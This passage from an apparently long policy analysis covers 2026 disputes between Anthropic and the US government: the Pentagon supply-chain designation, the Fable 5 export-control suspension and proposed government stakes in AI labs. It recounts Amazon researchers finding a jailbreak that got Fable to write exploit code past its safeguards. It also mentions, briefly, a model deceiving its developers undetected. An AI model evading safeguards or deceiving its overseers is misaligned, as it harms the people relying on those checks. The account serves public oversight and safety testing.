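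The text of the statute gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general phrase based on the specific ones before it. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought Section 4713 required the same hostile intent as Section 3252.

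The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. They also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

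That contradicts Lin, who reviewed much the same record. The rulings may differ partly because she was judging a ban covering every agency and a boycott by every military contractor. A wish to punish Anthropic explains orders that broad more easily than a contract dispute does. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a government with no wish to punish Anthropic might still have wanted after the company refused the contract term.

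The law firm worries that the decision could extend to other suppliers. If a supplier is a risk because it can withhold something the military wants, the Pentagon could perhaps blacklist a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

### Where the dispute stood in November

Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about Pentagon contracts because the Section 4713 designation was still in force, though his statement sounded like defiance of Lin's ruling a week earlier. He may also have been addressing others in the administration, which was not entirely united about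 Anthropic, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director. A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, and so did the government on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

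Such requests rarely succeed. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in place, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* found no further action in the case. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

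There was no sign of a settlement either. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go further than those in the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop all but two. He may have been describing the terms before that offer.

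### OpenAI's agreement and support from other labs' staff

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the orders against Anthropic, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report. Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. The deal apparently also included technical safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked to The Information, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater" and much of OpenAI's messaging "straight up lies". He wrote this about a competitor on the day the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, so it is poor evidence of what the safeguards could do.

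The reported terms of Google's April 2026 agreement suggest that the Pentagon was willing to accept wording close to Anthropic's two limits, provided that the supplier had no veto. Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits by technical means either, but it could have sued over a breach or ended the contract. An outright ban on autonomous weapons also leaves less room for interpretation than Google's requirement of "appropriate" human oversight.

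Some employees of competing labs sided with Anthropic. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and 149 former judges filed another, according to the court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 people who work on AI at major companies told Lin that the orders would discourage experts from debating AI's dangers in public. The employees' support may have helped Anthropic's free speech argument, but it did not stop their employers from working with the Pentagon.

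### What the dispute cost

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026. The boycott could have cost the company far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

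By November, Anthropic was claiming that its exclusion had cost it billions in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has confirmed the company's figure. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly, and the government cited that growth as evidence that the label had not hurt the company's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction had lifted the worst of the penalties.

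No cloud provider is known to have abandoned Anthropic. Alphabet and Microsoft both bought more of its shares at the November listing, two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Investors generally seem to have thought Anthropic could withstand the dispute. The shares fell towards the offer price around the time of Michael's CNBC interview, but they had already dropped from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on their first day, so the interview was probably not the main cause.

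The orders may have affected other companies more than Anthropic. In April, a contracting industry source told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that contractors feared losing business over past decisions and public positions unrelated to the quality of their work, according to an article in Washington Technology. A lab that saw what happened to Anthropic might never raise its objections, and nobody outside the lab would know it had any.

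### What did the resisting

Anthropic kept the two limits through nine months of open pressure from the US government. That counts against premise 4 of the steering argument, that a company's internal rules give way under outside pressure.

Anthropic's leaders decided to refuse. Amodei conducted the negotiations and announced the refusal himself. He did this before the founders gained their controlling share in the stock market listing, so he didn't need special voting rights. There is no public record of the Long-Term Benefit Trust playing a part, and by one account it did not gain its board majority until April. The trust could matter if management ever wanted to give in, but in this dispute management's position was consistent with Anthropic's mission.

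Anthropic was defending its contract terms, but they gave it little protection because the Pentagon could cancel the contract. The terms did make the disagreement explicit, whereas a lab without written limits could have gradually allowed the same uses without anyone having to make a decision.

Anthropic had enough money to afford the refusal. Refusing would have been much harder for a lab that got a third of its revenue from the government, or one whose parent company wanted other government contracts. But Anthropic's money could not have saved it if Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed the boycott, because it would have had few other places to buy enough computing power. The courts were probably decisive in preventing that. Lin blocked the boycott within weeks, and the government never seriously defended it.

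However, courts protect a lab only from unlawful pressure, and the law can change. Congress could replace "adversary" with "any person" in Section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit has already upheld a designation that does much of what the Pentagon wanted. By late November, the Section 4713 designation had been in force for more than eight months, giving competitors time to take over Anthropic's military work.

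Anthropic also benefited from being hard to replace. The government kept using Claude during a war and sought access to Mythos while telling judges that it couldn't trust the company that made them. The Pentagon is working to end its dependence. Michael has promised that the Pentagon will "never again" rely on a single model, and by April seven other AI companies had agreed to let it use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept control over the terms on which it sells Claude, but its refusal did little to limit what the American military can do with AI.

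## Government review of new models before release

The Pentagon wanted to decide how it could use a model it was already paying for. In the summer of 2026, other parts of the US government wanted a say in which new models AI companies released and when. President Trump set up a voluntary review on 2 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

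### What the June order asks of developers

The review covers only models that are unusually good at hacking. Under the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark. A developer can then take part in three ways:

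- It can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
- It can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
- It can choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their weaknesses early.

The 30 days come before a limited release, so the public might wait much longer. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, including rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use the models it receives.

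A developer that declines the review faces no penalty under the order. Section 3, which sets up the review, states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, so the order does not protect developers from an agency that uses another law to require a licence.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May that allowed up to 90 days for review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already on their flights. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March, had phoned the president. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*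 (Buntz, 2026) reports that they argued a 90-day review would slow American labs in their race with China. Trump publicly gave much the same reason for cancelling.

Sacks also passed on some industry members' fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. That fear was reasonable, given what soon happened to Anthropic. But Musk and Zuckerberg each control a company that builds large AI models, so they also had a commercial interest in a short review.

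The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft. According to people who spoke to Semafor, Musk and the others prevailed because they could appeal to officials who wanted faster development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Their victory was small. Trump signed the order 12 days later, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was the cut from 90 days to 30, which was still longer than the 14 days some in the industry had wanted, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, BGR's managing director, who was once a lawyer for Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument.

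Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends on whether the public would have been better off with the 90-day window. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so persuading a government to adopt a good policy is not capture. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the security benefits of the longer window outweighed its drawbacks, but accept that reasonable people can disagree. They also question whether the government had enough staff to handle it, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

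Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. In 15 of the interviews, experts described companies shaping which issues policymakers consider, and in 13 they described direct advocacy. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

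Sacks had accused Anthropic of the opposite strategy in October 2025, claiming that it was using fear to obtain favorable regulation. Economists have long worried about established companies that welcome strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. Wei and colleagues are wary of such accusations when they come from people with a commercial interest in weaker rules. Both kinds of influence are possible at once, and in May 2026 the president was listening to the companies that wanted less review.

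### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release without strong safeguards. Fable had those safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations, to defend their own systems. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

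Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

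Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of approved Mythos users, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

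The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

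Amazon gave the government information, and officials acted on it. Amazon had not threatened to withhold chips or money from the lab. A sincere security concern is the most likely explanation for Jassy's call, since he may not have expected export controls and the withdrawal hurt a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. But Amazon also develops competing models. A supplier that tests a lab's models and talks regularly to officials can affect what the lab releases without using its contracts with the lab.

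### What Anthropic could have refused

Anthropic was able to refuse the first request. It had much less choice about the letter, because Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. In theory it could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order also covered its foreign employees, including some it might have needed to fix the problem.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which export-control law lets officials use to tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country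 and did not explain how Fable would help military intelligence.

The harder legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. But Fable's users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

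Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government a better chance. He argues that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a cyberweapon. But he also notes a difficulty for the government. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought the existing law did not cover it. He called the order's legal basis "plausible", but wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which takes the letter into account, is more doubtful because the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

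Anthropic might therefore have won in court, but probably not much sooner than it settled. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic got an injunction 17 days after suing, which was fast for a court but nearly as long as the roughly 18 days that Fable was offline. A company called Legion Legaltech did sue over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

### How the suspension ended

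Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic's one technical change, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. By then, the company had tested the technique on other models. In one case Amazon had got Fable to write code that exploited a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

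These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked Fable for help that people defending software need every day. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and none of this would have happened if it had paused access or moved quickly to fix the problem.

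If Anthropic is right, the suspension made the public only slightly safer. The government gained more from the promises that came with the settlement. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, warn officials about serious jailbreaks, set up teams to work on shared priorities, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" his decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson.

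Sacks denied that the order was related to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. An official told Axios that other companies' models were below the level the government considered a threat, which would explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do what Amazon reported casts doubt on that explanation, though officials may have worried more about what else a jailbroken Fable could do.

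### When a voluntary review stops being voluntary

The government next asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners when the company announced the model on 26 June, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's statement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, said that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the long-term default. The limits were gone by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the partners as government-approved, while a White House official said that the administration had not cleared the model because no clearance was necessary.

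The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had to answer the request while Fable was still offline, and an official had already said that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. A lab in that position would probably agree to a short delay even if it thought the delay was pointless.

A review is voluntary only if a lab can decline it without expecting the government to punish it some other way. By that test, several of the arrangements of June 2026 were less voluntary than they looked:

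| Arrangement | Formal status | What a lab risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Access for up to 30 days under the June order | Voluntary | No penalty in the order, but agencies kept their other powers |
| Request to withdraw Fable | Voluntary | An export-control order, which followed within hours |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Binding | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary | Nothing stated, though Anthropic's case was a warning |
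| Anthropic's promises of 30 June | Voluntary | New controls on its models |

The government could also make review a condition of its contracts. A lab could refuse, but it would lose the government as a customer. Hegseth had already used contracts this way to demand that labs allow "any lawful use" of their AI models.

The order also came less than two weeks after Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus for its stock market listing on 1 June. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off the company's models again, could have obstructed the listing. Anthropic held out against the Pentagon for nine months but gave the Commerce Department most of what it wanted within three weeks, when it would otherwise have had no new model to sell.

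Anthropic may also have conceded more easily because it broadly agreed with the government's aim. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the order came at a few hours' notice and did not explain what the company had done wrong.

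That objection is hard to answer. A company that doesn't know what standard it must meet will try to please the officials who apply it, and those officials can ask for things unrelated to safety. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, officials would improvise under pressure. The Fable order came less than three weeks later.

### What outside review can do for a lab's safety staff

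When a lab's safety team wants another month to test a model, it has to persuade managers to give up a month of revenue and perhaps lose customers to a competitor. If every lab had to wait a month for an outside review, the team would get that time without having to persuade them. Such a rule would also ease the competitive pressure that led Anthropic in February to weaken its pledge to pause.

The June order cannot do this as written, because participation is voluntary. A lab that takes part may release its model later than one that doesn't, which puts the most careful companies at a disadvantage. The safety team gets extra time only if managers volunteer for the review, and they can change their minds when a competitor is about to release a better model.

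Outside reviewers can also find what a company has missed. Before the release, the American and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Amazon still found a new way around them within about two days of the release. The jailbreak may have been minor, but the same testers could miss a more serious one.

Government reviewers have weaknesses, though. The June order covers only hacking, so officials could find nothing wrong with a model that deceives its developers but isn't good at breaking into computers. The NSA also spies on foreign computer systems, and it had reportedly begun using an earlier version of Mythos by April. An agency that can use a dangerous ability has reasons both to have a lab remove it and to leave it in place. A classified benchmark makes it hard for outsiders to check which motive prevailed.

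Independent evaluators working inside labs could avoid some of these problems. In September Amodei proposed that labs admit such evaluators, Anthropic promised to do so, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could examine a model during training, when changes are easier to make. They could also support an employee whose concerns managers could otherwise ignore.

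But the labs have only promised access, and they can presumably withdraw it. To have much effect, the evaluators would need to be free to report their findings to someone who can act on them, such as a regulator or, at OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee.

Outside audits are harder for a lab to abandon when state law requires them, because only a legislature or a court can undo the requirement. To skip an audit, managers would have to break the law, which directors of Delaware companies are not allowed to do for profit. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason not to upset it, so the value of an audit depends largely on who appoints the auditor and who reads the report. State laws also reduce the power of any one presidential administration, which a lab in a dispute with the president might welcome.

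In May, OpenAI was pressing for state regulation, and Semafor reported that the White House had given it permission. Trump had earlier threatened states that passed AI laws he disliked. If companies help write the state rules, the influence that Wei and colleagues describe will move from Washington to the state capitals, where legislators often have fewer technical staff.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

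On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company that ignores it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, which made the committee commitment easy for them to accept. The auditor could matter more, particularly at xAI, where Musk otherwise decides who checks the lab's work.

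An unenforceable promise can still have some effect, because staff can cite it to their managers and journalists can ask whether the company has kept it. But the Fable episode suggests that the administration may enforce promises selectively, by using export controls or contracts against companies it is already angry with.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that the task force's charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

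Several of the people involved took part in the disputes with Anthropic. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo on the company, is one of three vice chairs, and Hegseth and Bessent are members. Sacks will advise from outside. They know the subject well, but Anthropic could reasonably doubt that they would be impartial.

The Force also seems unlikely to give safety staff more time. In September, Amodei argued that companies should slow down to evaluate new models properly, and Altman and Musk supported him. Clayton, the official in charge of federal AI policy, rejected the idea. He told CNBC that no American should think it "a good strategy", and told the Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first is high. He also plans to recommend how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to security breaches. Since June, those powers have included taking a model off the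 market with a letter.

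## Governments as shareholders in AI companies

A government that can order a model off the market already has power over the company that made it. Owning shares would also entitle it to part of the profits and perhaps give it a vote on who sits on the board. In 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both suggested that the American public should own part of the country's AI companies.

### The American proposals

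OpenAI raised the idea first. Sam Altman suggested a government stake to Trump in 2025 and discussed it again with senior officials in spring 2026, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In April, OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI and could pay its returns to households. OpenAI would donate shares to the government instead of selling them, according to a CNBC report cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

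Reports in July put the offer at 5%, according to *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American, at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company has since sought from investors.

Trump told reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that his team would look into it. When TIME asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview published around 1 October, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement appears to have followed, and nobody has published terms for the 5% stake.

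Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a Reuters source cited by CoinGape. The company has called for national sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) with stakes in AI, so it does not object to the public sharing in AI's profits. Its bad relations with the Pentagon would be an obvious reason not to invite this administration to become a shareholder, but the company has not given a reason.

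The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company, ten times the stake OpenAI reportedly offered the public. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put representatives on the company's board.

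Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026), the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and by August it had not moved further and still had only one sponsor.

### How many votes the shares would buy

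If the government acquired 5% of Anthropic's Class A stock, which is ordinary voting stock, it would have about 2.5% of the votes on general matters, because the class as a whole has 49.9%. It would have no vote on the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board. Other shareholders can remove only a few directors, and only if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree.

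| Government's stake | Anthropic: share of general votes | OpenAI: share of the votes on removing directors | Directors it could choose alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 6.6% | None |
| 9.9% | 4.9% | 12.9% | None |
| 50% | 25% | 57.5% | None |

The stakes in the Anthropic column are percentages of Class A stock. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so a stake of 5% of the whole company, held entirely in Class A stock, would carry somewhat more than 2.5% of the votes. The OpenAI column assumes that the company issues new shares with one vote each and that stakes have otherwise not changed since October 2025.

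The government could not outvote Anthropic's founders even if it owned half of the Class A stock, because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. If it owned half of OpenAI, it could block other shareholders from removing any director. It could also remove directors itself if Microsoft voted with it, but the Foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choice.

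A stake would still give the government some useful rights. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose. With a 5% holding, the government could also sue either company for neglecting its duties as a public benefit corporation, which few others could do at OpenAI while it remains private. But the government already has stronger ways to get information from a lab, and a court would be unlikely to overturn a reasonable decision by the board.

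### How a law or a veto could change the result

Congress can override a company's charter, and Sanders's bill would do so. It would require a company to issue shares to the Treasury in proportion to every class of its stock, regardless of any charter rules on how many shares it may issue or who must approve them. Those classes seem to include the special shares that give founders and guardians their control.

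At Anthropic, the Treasury would therefore receive half of the Class A stock and a second Class F share. Together these would carry half of 49.9% and half of 50.1% of general votes, or exactly 50%. That is almost as good as a majority, because the government would lose a contested vote only if every other shareholder voted against it.

The Treasury would also receive a second Class T share, which would give it as many votes as the trust in electing most of the board. Directors of Delaware companies normally stay in office until someone replaces them, so a tie would probably keep the current directors in place. At OpenAI, the Treasury would hold as much Class N stock as the Foundation. OpenAI's charter assumes that the Foundation controls that class, so if the two disagreed, a court might have to decide who appoints the directors.

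The government's representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill protects them from lawsuits for doing so, even if they neglect a duty under the company's charter or public benefit law. A representative on OpenAI's board could thus consider jobs in a safety decision, even though the attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission in such decisions.

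Another part of the bill has received less attention but would change the labs almost as much. AI companies would have 90 days to separate from any other business. Google would have to give up DeepMind, and SpaceX would have to give up xAI. An AI company could not share directors with any organisation outside the industry, which would end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its Foundation. The bill also forbids entities with other businesses to "hold" an AI company. If that covers minority stakes, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to sell their shares in the labs.

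The bill would therefore weaken several of the outside influences on labs while making the government more powerful than any of them. Courts might strike it down. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and companies would surely argue that a tax consisting of half their stock and seats on their boards is really a seizure.

A government can also bargain for a veto, without any new law, by asking for a golden share. This gives its holder specific powers regardless of how much of the company it owns, so the figures in the table would not matter. The company would have to agree, and at Anthropic the founders could refuse. But a lab under as much pressure as Anthropic was while Fable 5 was offline might accept. A golden share would be much harder to escape than the promises Anthropic made to officials.

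### Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration has already taken stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two best-known deals work very differently.

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had already funded. Thubron gives the price as $11.1 billion, apparently by including $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% cheaply, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant gives Intel a reason to keep the factories but doesn't let the government order it to keep them.

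Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign, then dropped the demand after meeting him. The government therefore had influence over the company before it owned any shares.

At US Steel the government paid nothing and got much more control. In June 2025 Trump approved the company's takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan, which President Biden had blocked, on condition that the government receive a golden share. The share lets the president appoint one director, and the company needs his consent to move its headquarters, transfer production abroad or close certain plants, among other things. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after the administration objected and, according to the Wall Street Journal, used its powers under the golden share.

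| | Intel | US Steel | ByteDance's main Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's economic stake | About 9.9% | None | 1% |
| Directors it chooses | None | One | One of three |
| Veto | None | A list of major decisions | Terms not fully public |
| What it offered or could withhold | Grants | Approval of a takeover | Permission to operate |

OpenAI's reported offer sounds closer to the Intel deal, and similar terms would leave the Foundation in control. A lab would have more to fear from terms like US Steel's. A government might, for example, demand a veto over moving research abroad, ending service to the military or changing the terms on which the military can use a model. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could stop supplying Claude if the two sides couldn't agree, but the government could have prevented that if it had held such a veto.

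### China's one-percent stakes

Chinese state funds buy what officials call "special management shares", usually a stake of about 1% in a technology company's domestic subsidiary with the right to appoint a director. In 2020 a state-backed investor took such a stake in a unit of Weibo, a social network. Another took one in 2021 in the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A fund linked to China's internet regulator took a stake in a unit of Alibaba in early 2023.

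A director with one vote out of three cannot outvote the other two, but can attend meetings, see documents and object before a decision becomes public. TikTok has said that the stake in ByteDance's Chinese unit exists because of licensing rules for news and video, and has no effect on ByteDance's business abroad. Outsiders can't easily verify this because they don't see the board's discussions.

The Chinese state used these stakes mainly to supervise online media, and it has directed AI labs without them. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register chatbots that could influence public opinion and submit them to a security assessment. The chatbots' answers must uphold "core socialist values".

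DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that problems with the chips had delayed the model. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If the reports are accurate, the Chinese state could influence the pace of a lab's research without owning any of its shares.

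The United States has more independent courts, where labs can challenge government orders as unlawful. A shareholding might therefore be more useful to an American president, because a lab would find it much harder to challenge a veto it had agreed to.

### Money from the Gulf

Several labs already have foreign governments as investors. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and joined Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, in January 2025. Qatari and Omani state funds invested in xAI in December 2024. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI.

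Anthropic was more hesitant about Gulf state investment. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A firm owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million worth. In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without the region's capital. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX helped lead the next one in February 2026.

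Amodei wrote in the memo that Anthropic would accept investors who wanted only a financial return, but still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use control of the computers to gain military power. The distinction makes sense because a shareholder without votes can sell or decline to invest again, while a state that hosts a data centre can cut off its electricity or seize the machines.

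He also recognised that investors who might contribute to the next round have some influence even without asking for it, and he expected that the largest sums might come with requests. He chose to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to them. Its stock market listing has since made that easier, because the company can sell shares to the public. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board.

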